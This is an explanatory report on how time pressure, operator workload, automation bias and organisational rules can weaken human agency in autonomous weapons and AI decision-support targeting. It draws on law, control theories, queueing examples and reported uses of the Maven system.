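# What weakens human agency in autonomous targeting, and how states could identify it

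## What human agency in targeting is and what it requires

Human agency in targeting is a person's capacity to act intentionally and to affect which target a weapon strikes and whether it strikes at all. Armed forces use two kinds of technology that can affect this capacity. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. A decision support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. States have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years and began discussing decision support systems more recently. A concern in both debates is that a person can be formally in charge of an attack but have very little influence on it.

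In a hypothetical case, a duty officer in a command post is reviewing a building that a decision support system has listed as a rocket store. Her screen shows the coordinates, a confidence score of 91 per cent and a satellite picture that is four days old. Eleven more entries are waiting, and her unit expects an answer within a minute. She can press "approve" or "reject", but she cannot see which data led the software to the building, and she has nobody to ask. She approves the entry, not knowing that the rockets were removed two days ago and three families have moved in. She was free to reject the entry but had no reason to, and the log will correctly record that an officer took the decision.

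### The targeting cycle and the two kinds of system

Her click comes late in a longer process. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several published military doctrines into a cycle of four phases. Commanders first set goals. Staff then identify targets, draw up target lists and choose the means of attack. Next, forces execute the mission, finding and attacking the person or object, and afterwards they assess the effect. In practice the phases overlap and feed back into one another. The attack happens during mission execution, but the decision behind it may have begun much earlier, when commanders set a goal or staff put a name on a list.

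Autonomous weapons operate only during mission execution. People give the weapon a target profile, a set of technical features such as the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle, and the weapon compares what its sensors detect with that profile. People therefore decide on a type of target, and the weapon later applies that decision to particular objects. This does not require artificial intelligence, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

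Decision support systems are used in more of the targeting cycle. They can describe a situation, predict what an enemy will do or recommend an action, including a target. Nadibaidze's *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* gives the examples of the American Maven Smart System, which highlights potential targets from surveillance data, and the Ukrainian programs Kropyva and GIS Arta, which pass the positions of Russian forces to artillery units in real time. A person using these systems still makes each decision, so a mistaken recommendation does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian.

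Whether a system is an autonomous weapon depends on its use as much as its design. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun point out that even without a change of mode, an operator who passively approves whatever a decision support system recommends has in effect turned it into an autonomous weapon.

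People often describe the human role in targeting by its position relative to a decision "loop". Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, explains the usual terms. People in the loop must authorise the release of force, either by considering specific targets or by choosing from a list. People on the loop supervise a system that can detect and fire on its own, and they may have only a veto that expires after a short time. When people are off the loop, nobody takes part or supervises. These terms describe where a person is in the process, but not what that person can know or do there. They also draw attention to the last step and away from earlier ones, such as preparing the data.

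### What the law expects of people

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

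Article 36 (2016), a British non-profit organisation, reads Articles 51, 52 and 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions as placing these duties on people. A military objective must offer an advantage in the circumstances at the time, and somebody has to assess that advantage. On this reading, only people apply the law, and a machine carries out a process that a commander took into account when judging whether the attack was lawful.

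Blanchard and Bruun report broad recognition that IHL permits people to use automated tools for parts of these judgements. They also report wide acceptance that such reliance has a limit, because people must retain agency. Exactly how far, and on what terms, a commander may rely on such tools remains in dispute.

### Agency and its neighbours

The definition at the head of this section follows Bode (2026), who said at informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva on 16 June 2026 that she understands human agency as "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes". This definition requires both an intention and an effect. The duty officer meets it only on a loose reading, because she meant to press the button and pressing it had consequences. But she meant to destroy rockets, and an intention counts for little when the person has no way of telling whether her action will achieve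 it.

Nadibaidze adds the missing knowledge requirement by defining agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee the system's effects in context, to decide, and to act on the decision in a way that preserves responsibility. The two definitions are compatible if "intentional" is read strictly, because a person can intend an outcome only with some idea of what the action will cause.

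In her earlier brief, Bode went further and described agency as "distributed" between people and machines. The software determines what the officer sees first and what she never sees, so her choice is partly a product of the interaction. Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum from more human agency to more machine agency. This is a useful correction to the view that the machine is only a tool under human control. But it makes weapons harder to test, because the law still holds people responsible and someone has to determine what a particular person could do. This report therefore uses "agency" to mean a person's capacity, which the machine can enlarge or shrink.

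Four other words often stand in for agency and should be kept separate:

- Control is a relation between a person and a system. The system does what the person has decided, within limits that the person has set.
- Judgement is the forming of a view, on grounds, about whether to attack.
- Responsibility concerns who must answer for the attack, usually afterwards.
- Presence means only that somebody was there.

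In practice, a person can have judgement, control or responsibility without the others. A sailor who sees a missile heading for the wrong ship and cannot recall it may judge the situation well but has no control over the missile. A person with a working "reject" button has some control, however little they know. Someone who exercised hardly any judgement or control can still be held responsible, a position for which Bode borrows Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone". Diplomats tend to treat judgement and control as one requirement. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a later text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

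Presence is the weakest of the four and the easiest to prove, which is probably why it is so often mistaken for the others. Bode calls the result nominal human control, in which people appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. She links it to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

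### Three accounts of meaningful human control

Most of the theory on this subject uses the term "meaningful human control", which the NGO Article 36 introduced in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

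Article 36 bases four elements on the same premises. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. Those users need accurate information about the outcome they seek, the technology and the place where it will operate. A person must judge and act in good time, with some chance to intervene later. Accountability must extend beyond the commander to those who produce and maintain the system and those who supply the information.

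This requires a person to make a judgement about a specific military objective, in the circumstances of the moment, for each attack. An attack may involve several strikes on several objects, but if a commander could call a month of strikes across a province one "attack", a single decision would cover them all and the law would constrain very little. Article 36 regards stretching the word this way as a danger to the legal framework itself. It acknowledges that it does not settle how much information or time is enough, and that "meaningful" marks a threshold states still have to negotiate. Critics are right that the word is vague, but "appropriate" and "effective" would be just as vague until somebody defined them.

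*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a working paper from an American think tank, starts from how soldiers use weapons now and identifies three components of meaningful human control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. And the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control.

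Horowitz and Scharre argued mainly against a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which would require a commander to have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. They replied that nobody has had such awareness since the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers but is still in control. They contrasted the pilot with Peter Asaro's example of a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on. Both act on a signal from a machine, but the pilot combines it with what he knows about the weapon, the possible targets and the overall situation to judge whether this engagement is lawful.

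The comparison is persuasive, but a standard fitted to existing practice will tend to approve that practice. Horowitz and Scharre include among their examples of control the human-supervised defensive systems that at least 30 countries had. In a footnote, they also cite the Patriot's destruction of two friendly aircraft in 2003 as an example of a failure for which nobody may be held accountable.

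Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most detailed account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapt a theory of free will by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The mechanism doesn't respond to reasons in someone acting under a powerful drug, and it isn't the person's own if they have been brainwashed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the mechanism and derive two conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

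Tracking means that the whole system, people and machines together, responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. This account uses conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander uses some method to find out whether children are present at a target. The method tracks the fact if it would report children if there were any, and would not report them if there were none. A method can give correct answers without tracking the facts. Its example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake but was found to be relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

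Tracing requires at least one person in the design or use of the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognize that others may legitimately hold that person accountable for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. All of them mean well, but none satisfies the condition because none has both kinds of understanding.

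This account requires less of the operator than Article 36 does, and more of the organisation. The reasons that the system tracks may be those of designers or legislators, and the person with the required understanding may be far from the attack in time and place. Under this account, a person can also have control and still act wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage has meaningful human control, and is culpable because of it.

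### A test in two parts and five conditions

The three accounts differ over who must judge and when, but they broadly agree that the judgement must depend on the facts and that the attack must depend on the judgement. For any named person and any particular attack, we can test this by asking whether a different judgement by that person would have changed the outcome, and whether the person formed the judgement on adequate grounds.

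The question about the outcome comes from the effect in Bode's definition and from the treaty duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Showing that a cancel button works in the laboratory is not enough to answer it. If a rejected target goes back on the list and the next shift approves it, the refusal has done little more than delay the attack.

The question about grounds comes from Roff and Moyes's premise about the fire button and from the tracking condition. It can be put as whether the officer would have had a fair chance of noticing if the building had been a home. "Adequate" is used in Horowitz and Scharre's sense of enough to assess whether the action is lawful. It does not require certainty, so a person can pass the test and still be wrong.

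Behind the two questions lie five conditions, which are this reference's own working scheme; no treaty body has endorsed it.

1. Time to judge: the person has long enough to consider this target before the decision takes effect.
2. Adequate knowledge: the person knows enough about the target, the surroundings and the system's limits.
3. Independent judgement: the person can reach a conclusion that differs from the machine's, and would do so if the facts called for it.
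4. Power over the outcome: the person has a working means to start, withhold, limit or stop the attack.
5. Authority to refuse: the organisation lets the person use that means, and the refusal stands.

Time, knowledge and independence belong to the question about grounds, and power and authority to the question about the outcome. The literature supports them unevenly. Almost every author mentions information, and most mention time. Authority gets less attention, although Blanchard and Bruun's "control architectures" include the arrangements that determine who may authorise the use of a system, and Bode recommends ways for users to contest a system's outputs. Authority is separate from power because an officer can have a working button but not dare to press it.

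The scheme leaves out two of Article 36's elements, accountability and reliable technology. Accountability matters, but it mostly concerns what happens after an attack, and a court can hold someone accountable who had no agency at all. Reliable technology also matters, but this report treats it as a variable, meaning a feature of the weapon, person, task, place or organisation that can change and that raises or lowers agency. The user of an unreliable weapon knows less about what it will do.

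How much of each condition is enough will vary. An officer planning a strike on a bridge can have days to decide, while the crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an operator approves two hundred recommendations without checking any, and all two hundred turn out to be lawful targets. The outcome depended on her, since she could have rejected each one, but she had no grounds for approving them. She would have approved a school just as readily, so her perfect record is not evidence that she could tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. On this account, she had no meaningful agency over those attacks, even though nobody was wrongfully harmed.

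One objection with some force is that trusting a good instrument is itself a reason, and that the fighter pilot does the same. The operator would have grounds of a sort if she knew from tests that the software is rarely wrong about this kind of target in this kind of terrain, and if she would notice when the terrain changed. But those grounds would be about the system rather than the building in front of her, and it is unsettled whether they would satisfy a duty to verify the target. Blanchard and Bruun raise the same doubt when they ask whether relying on probabilistic advice erodes the context-specific nature of the obligations.

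A soldier who lays a landmine makes a real decision, without which there would be no explosion, but he does not decide who treads on it. Laying a mine on a guarded military road for one night is close to attacking a target he has judged. But if a mine is still in a field ten years later, after the war, his judgement has no bearing on the farmer who crosses it. The mechanism is the same in both cases, so the weapon alone does not show how much agency he had. Assessing that requires looking at the particular attack and how long before it he made his judgement.

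Next, a commander sends an autonomous weapon against a class of warship. She confines it to a small stretch of open sea, which she has just surveyed, and to thirty minutes. Five minutes in, the radio link fails, and she can no longer affect the attack. But she had already decided what the weapon could attack and where, using good information that had little time to go out of date. Under the scheme, she has agency over the attack because of these limits. Horowitz and Scharre would probably agree, since they accept weapons that nobody can recall after launch. Those who require a human decision close in time to each attack would disagree, and there is a serious dispute over whether judgement before launch is enough. The operator at the failed link has no agency over the attack, so people involved in the same attack can differ in whether they have agency over it.

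The last case is an operator who supervises an air defence system with a fifteen-second veto. A symbol appears on his screen with no track history, and he has no second sensor to consult. He can stop the engagement, so the outcome depends on him, but he has too little information to decide better than chance. His control is only nominal, and adding a second operator with the same screen would not help.

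An operator who cannot verify an engagement still knows that he cannot. If his orders allow him to veto every such engagement, he regains some agency over the use of the system, though not over the choice of target. With the same equipment but orders to let the system fire unless he has positive proof of an error, he has no agency.

### Where the evidence comes from

Testing real systems against the five conditions requires evidence about how people behave with machines, much of which comes from decision support and civilian automation. Some of the military evidence is second-hand. For example, Nadibaidze's account of Israeli personnel who appeared to "rubber stamp" targets within seconds draws on published investigations into systems that outsiders cannot inspect.

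Each application of such findings to autonomous weapons needs its own argument. A user of decision support responds to a series of recommendations, and a researcher can count how many wrong ones the user accepts. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has no recommendations to accept or reject. She has to predict how the weapon will behave in a place she may not see, so her mistakes are likely to be wrong predictions. Findings about short deadlines or wandering attention probably apply to a person who supervises a weapon with a veto, because that task closely resembles monitoring other automated systems. They are much less informative about a person who sets the weapon's limits and then stops supervising it.

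## Time, workload and the number of weapons one person supervises

The time a person has to judge is probably the easiest of the five conditions to measure. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, refer to informed choices "within adequate timeframes". Whether a timeframe is adequate depends on four variables that people often lump together under words like "tempo" or "workload".

The time available per decision runs from when a request reaches the person until the attack goes ahead or the chance to attack passes. An incoming missile, a commander's order or a software timer may set this limit. The arrival rate is the number of requests that reach the person per hour. The number of systems per person is how many weapons, drones or streams of recommendations he or she supervises. Competing tasks are whatever else the person has to do at the same time, such as answering headquarters on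 the radio.

Time, workload and the number of weapons can each change while the others stay the same. The duty officer in the command post works with a single piece of software but has twelve entries to get through. If her unit gave her an hour instead of a minute, she would have only five minutes for each entry, and less if the telephone rang. A drone supervisor may oversee eight aircraft but have only one question to answer all night. A cap on the number of weapons per operator would restrict the drone supervisor without helping the duty officer.

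### Approval steps and veto windows

Under an approval step, an attack goes ahead only if a person authorizes it, whereas under a veto window it goes ahead unless a person stops it before a deadline. An operator with plenty of time can do the same things under either arrangement. If the operator doesn't respond in time, the target is left alone under an approval step but attacked under a veto window. Overloading an operator who must approve attacks therefore causes delays and missed targets, which mostly disadvantage the attacker. When the operator has only a veto, overload leads to attacks that nobody has reviewed, which harm whoever is at the target.

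Armed forces have a serious reason to use vetoes in air and missile defence, where a ship could be sunk if nobody answers an approval request in time. That reason is much weaker for a planned strike on a building, because the building will usually still be there in an hour.

An approval step gives less protection if the organisation punishes delay. An operator with a long list can clear it by approving everything, and time pressure may also make people rely more on the machine. Operators can also have less time to veto than the stated length of the window, because the window opens when the request appears on the screen, which may be well before anybody looks at it. An operator who spends the first 25 seconds of a 30-second window on another weapon has five seconds left to decide.

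### The fan-out formula

Research on robots offers a formula for how many machines one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, wanted to measure how far a robot stretches its user's attention. They defined neglect time as the time a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time the user needs to instruct it again. One robot then takes up a share of the user's time equal to interaction effort divided by the sum of the two. The number of robots the user can operate, called the fan-out, is one divided by that share. Later authors usually write it as

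FO = NT / IT + 1

where NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. A robot that runs alone for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention has a fan-out of 18/2 + 1 = 10. While it runs, the user can attend to nine others.

The threshold that defines neglect time concerns how well the machine performs its task, which is a problem for weapons. An autonomous weapon that finds and hits objects without help can perform well for a long time, whatever the objects are. More autonomy raises the fan-out, the number of weapons one operator can supervise, without giving the operator more time for any target. To study agency with the formula, researchers would have to redefine neglect time as the time until the weapon next does something that a person ought to judge.

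The formula also has flaws in its original field. In their 2004 paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood found that their measurements of neglect time were far too high. They had placed simulated robots at random, given them goals and timed how long the robots made progress. Real users stepped in sooner, because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get around an obstacle. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command.

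Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divided it into four parts: watching all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. The first two should take longer as the number of robots grows, so adding robots because the fan-out allows it would lower the fan-out.

More recent work mostly agrees that the formula is too generous. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, attributes the overestimate to variables that mix up what the robot can do with how the human behaves. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *ON THE REDEFINITION OF FAN OUT METRIC FOR HUMAN ROBOT INTERACTIONS*, object that it ignores false alarms. The one result in the other direction comes from *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*,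 which reports that the maximum team size is always equal to or higher than fan-out and depends on how much the times vary and on the order in which the user serves the robots. But the simulated robots in that work were surveying an area, so a robot kept waiting only lost some coverage.

### Experiments with several vehicles

Olsen and Wood measured how many robots people kept active in simulated mazes. Eight people at a time raced for prize money. Each had 18 robots and had to touch 10 hidden targets with them. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, a second type bounced off, and a third planned a path around obstacles within sensor range. When obstacles covered 35 per cent of the maze, people kept an average of 1.5 simple robots, 2.9 bouncing robots or 5.1 planning robots active. When obstacles covered 22 per cent, the average for planning robots rose to 9.1.

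The same people, using the same machines and screen, could therefore handle almost twice as many robots in easier terrain. A manufacturer's statement that one operator can supervise nine vehicles means little unless it describes the terrain. Tripling the speed of the simple robots also cut the average number a person could keep busy from 2.5 to 0.9, which is less than one robot working all the time.

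*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) studied a task closer to targeting. Its 12 participants each supervised four simulated armed drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were serving officers or officer cadets, though none had operated drones in service. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13, while answering questions from a simulated superior. The simulation ran several times faster than a real strike.

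Three people used each of four versions of the software. The simplest showed a table of times, and the second showed the same information as a timeline. The third predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for attention. They separated the time a drone spent in a queue, while the operator dealt with another one, from the time it needed help and the operator had not noticed. The queue accounted for an average of 35 seconds and failure to notice for 264 seconds. In the busier sessions, unnoticed problems made up 72 per cent of all waiting. They added this waiting time, WT, to the formula:

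FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Adding the new term lowered the predicted capacity in the busier sessions by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The drop was smallest for the version with the veto, which had seemed likely to remove most of the waiting.

The people whose software predicted busy periods struggled most. They kept adjusting the schedule to follow its suggestions and lost track of the drones, so a tool meant to reduce workload became a competing task. Only three people used each version, so this could be partly chance, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. The percentages should not be applied to a real weapon. The finding that people lose more time to problems they haven't noticed than to queues is more likely to hold elsewhere, but it also needs a larger test.

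Cummings and Mitchell also cite several earlier studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, whereas fan-out is the point at which they are busy all of the time.

### A worked example of a queue

A simple calculation shows why capacity runs out early. Suppose that each weapon needs on average one 2-minute review in every 20 minutes, so that fan-out is 10. Each request comes with a 10-minute veto window. Requests arrive at random, and the operator handles them in order. With n weapons, she is busy for a fraction u = n/10 of her time, which engineers call utilisation. In the standard model of such a queue, the chance that a review is still unfinished when the window closes is

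P = exp(−(1 − u) × 10/2)

where 10 is the length of the window and 2 the average length of a review, both in minutes.

| Weapons | Share of time busy | Average time from request to finished review | Reviews unfinished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 4 minutes | 8% |
| 7 | 70% | 7 minutes | 22% |
| 8 | 80% | 10 minutes | 37% |
| 9 | 90% | 20 minutes | 61% |
| 10 | 100% | grows without limit | approaches 100% |

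An operator supervising nine weapons is below her nominal capacity and has a tenth of her time free. Yet in 61 per cent of cases the weapon attacks before she has finished reviewing the target, so her judgement, however good, comes too late to affect the attack. If the weapon had to wait for her approval, those attacks would happen late instead of without a completed review.

The other three variables have similar effects. With five weapons, cutting the window to 5 minutes raises the share of unfinished reviews from 8 to 29 per cent. If messages from headquarters join the same queue, each taking two minutes and together taking up another fifth of her time, her workload with five weapons equals that of seven without the messages, and 22 per cent of reviews are unfinished. If the weapons enter a busier area and each sends twice as many requests, five weapons take up all of her time.

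The model assumes that the gaps between requests and the lengths of reviews vary randomly (both follow an exponential distribution), that the operator has no other tasks, and that she finishes every review even after its window has closed. The queue would be shorter if she dropped expired requests or if reviews were nearly equal in length. Most importantly, the model assumes that the weapons keep raising requests at the same rate however many are already waiting, which would suit a weapon that continues to flag new objects. If each weapon instead paused after each request until the operator answered it, the shares for five, eight and nine weapons would be about 3, 10 and 14 per cent.

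Other departures from the model would leave more reviews unfinished. Weapons launched together tend to reach the target area together, so their requests may arrive in a burst. In the model, the operator also notices every request immediately, which the participants in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment did not do. The exact percentages are therefore only illustrative. But under either assumption about waiting weapons, the share of unfinished reviews grows much faster than the number of weapons, even before the operator reaches nominal capacity. Anyone who sets staffing by fan-out will give up a good part of the operator's agency, and the staffing table will not show the loss.

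### What is known about Maven's speed

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented case of software speeding up real targeting, though most of the public figures are counts of targets and staff, which give little information about decisions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. It reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American campaign in Iraq that began in 2003. The Iraqi Freedom cell had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history.

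Probasco's account draws on interviews with people involved in the project, and her team watched one exercise. The comparison is therefore not an independent measurement. It covers output and staffing, not how well anyone judged a target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites it for a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting, but Probasco reports a hundredfold difference in staff.

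She also reports that army leaders hoped firing units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The goal was not specific to that cell, so this figure gives only a sense of scale.

The war against Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the American think tank CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* gives about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours and over 2,000 targets in six days. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed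 by AI* (2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000, or about 430 a day, which fits that estimate. Kahn and colleagues add that information reportedly reached senior commanders in minutes, where it had once taken hours or days.

A thousand targets in a day is roughly one every 86 seconds for the whole force. That rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each decision, because many teams may have worked in parallel and staff could have examined fixed sites such as airfields long before the war. It also doesn't show how many targets each person handled or what other work they had to do. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, the company that builds the system, declined to comment on its performance in Iran. Reported review times in Israel's operations in Gaza are more specific but disputed.

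### Where the saved time goes

Software can speed up targeting by reducing the time staff spend assembling data. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that staff used to spend about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent assembling it. A single map now replaces eight or nine separate programs, and copying coordinates between those programs took little judgement. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement.

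Software that speeds up data gathering can give staff more time to judge each target, but this depends on how the commander uses the time saved. Suppose that a target used to take 100 minutes of work, 97 for gathering data and 3 for analysis, and that software makes the gathering ten times faster. If the commander keeps the number of targets constant, staff can now spend about 90 minutes analysing each one. If the commander instead keeps the analysis at 3 minutes, staff can process nearly eight times as many targets but have no more time to judge each one.

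The limited evidence suggests that armed forces have mostly chosen to produce more targets or employ fewer staff. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the main purpose of deploying these systems is to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Probasco writes that the general in charge judged the project's progress by the efficiency of targeting. Her staffing comparison is consistent with this, since a cell that matches earlier output with a hundredth of the people has saved labour but may not have put the saving into judgement. If Cukor's 3 per cent were true of the old cell in Iraq, its 2,000 staff would have done as much analysis as 60 people working on it full-time, three times the size of the entire new cell. This calculation carries little weight, because Cukor's figure was a rough remark and may not apply to that cell.

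*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when the technology was introduced, and found no evidence that the technology reduced harm. This counts against the claim that faster processing automatically makes strikes more careful. It does not show that reviewers had less time, because harm also depends on the number of strikes, the choice of targets and the rules in force. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) seems right to treat speed and scale as both an opportunity and a risk, and to warn against assuming that a "support" system supports the person using it.

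Armed forces could settle much of this with records they may already hold. System logs could show how long each reviewer had an entry open, how many others were waiting and whether the reviewer looked at anything besides the recommendation. Comparing similar targets from before and after the software arrived would show whether the minutes of analysis per target went up or down. Comparing rejection rates at busy and quiet hours would also help, provided that the quality of the recommendations stayed the same. The most direct evidence would come from exercises in which the organisers hide known errors among the recommendations. Comparing the share of errors that reviewers catch at ten entries an hour and at forty would show whether the faster pace weakens their judgement.

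## Over-reliance, distrust and loss of attention

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a wrong target because the software recommended it, or reject a valid one because she distrusts software. In both cases her judgement is not independent, because it depends on her attitude to the software rather than the facts about the target.

One way to measure a reviewer's independent judgement is to compare how often she approves correct recommendations with how often she approves wrong ones. Her judgement adds information about the target only to the extent that the two rates differ. If she approves 95 per cent of both, or rejects 95 per cent of both, her decisions add none.

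### The variables and how researchers measure them

Automation bias, or undue reliance on a machine's output, produces two types of error. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing something the machine did not flag.

Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's advice even when it is correct or more reliable than the alternative. It is not necessarily safer than over-reliance, because the rejected advice can be a warning. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 after rejecting, by the paper's account, a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

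Three further variables concern what happens to people who leave work to a machine. Vigilance declines when people watch for rare events, and they miss more of them the longer they watch. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably come next, and people can lose it when they stop following the details themselves. Loss of skill means becoming less able to do the task unaided.

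| Variable | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Errors of commission | Give people wrong advice and count how often they follow it |
| Errors of omission | Withhold the alert for a real event and count how often people miss it |
| Algorithm aversion | Give correct advice to people who first answered wrongly and count how often they keep their answer |
| Decline of vigilance | Compare the share of rare signals that people detect early and late in a watch |
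| Loss of situation awareness | Pause the task, hide the screen and ask what is happening and what comes next |
| Loss of skill | Test people without the machine before and after a long period of using it |

These variables are distinct because they respond to different changes. A shorter shift will not help a rested reviewer who trusts the software too much. A drone supervisor with only one question to answer all night may be very suspicious of the software and still miss the question after six hours of watching a quiet screen. A gunner who has lost the skill of aiming by hand may see at once that the system has failed but be unable to take over. Following orders can also look like bias to an outside observer. If an officer approves everything because she has been instructed to trust the software, Kahn and colleagues would attribute the result to the organisation.

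A proposal that protects against one of these failures can work only if another is absent. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* suggests that operators should stop second-guessing individual strikes and instead watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements. They would no longer have to accept or reject a stream of recommendations, but they would have to watch for a rare event, and attention declines during that kind of task. They would also need to know what a normal pattern looks like. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* lists situational awareness, enough time and a working means to intervene as requirements for anyone who supervises an autonomous system.

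### Origins in the laboratory

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early experiment on automation bias in 1999. Students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, and some had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it did not report. They also followed its wrong instructions when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it.

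In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from a simulated expert system, which then stopped working. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced over-reliance to attention, since people look less at the raw data when a machine is monitoring it and other tasks compete for their time. They found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

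Much of the newer evidence comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review in which wrong advice overturned a clinician's correct judgement in 6 to 11 per cent of cases, and an estimate that wrong advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. Decision support can still improve results overall, as it did in the paper's own experiment, because the advice is right more often than it misleads.

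### Reliable machines

More accurate software can produce more automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people consistently made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is probably because someone who checks 300 recommendations and finds nothing wrong learns that checking rarely turns up an error, and has lost the habit by the time there is one. The review compared steady with varying accuracy, so steadiness may matter as much as accuracy.

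More accurate software can do less harm even when its reviewers exercise less independent judgement. Suppose that one program produces 20 wrong targets in every 1,000 and its reviewers catch a quarter of them, so 15 get through. Another produces 200 in every 1,000, and its reviewers, who have learned to be wary, catch three quarters, so 50 get through.

The danger appears when conditions change. If an armed force uses the accurate program in a city where it was never tested, and the program starts to produce 200 wrong targets per 1,000, reviewers who still catch only a quarter of them will let 150 through. The force can therefore infer little from a long record of accuracy about how well reviewers will catch errors when the program starts making more of them. It can find out only by planting errors itself.

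### Hurried people

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate in view. Half of the images had a time limit. They counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold used in genetic testing, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side.

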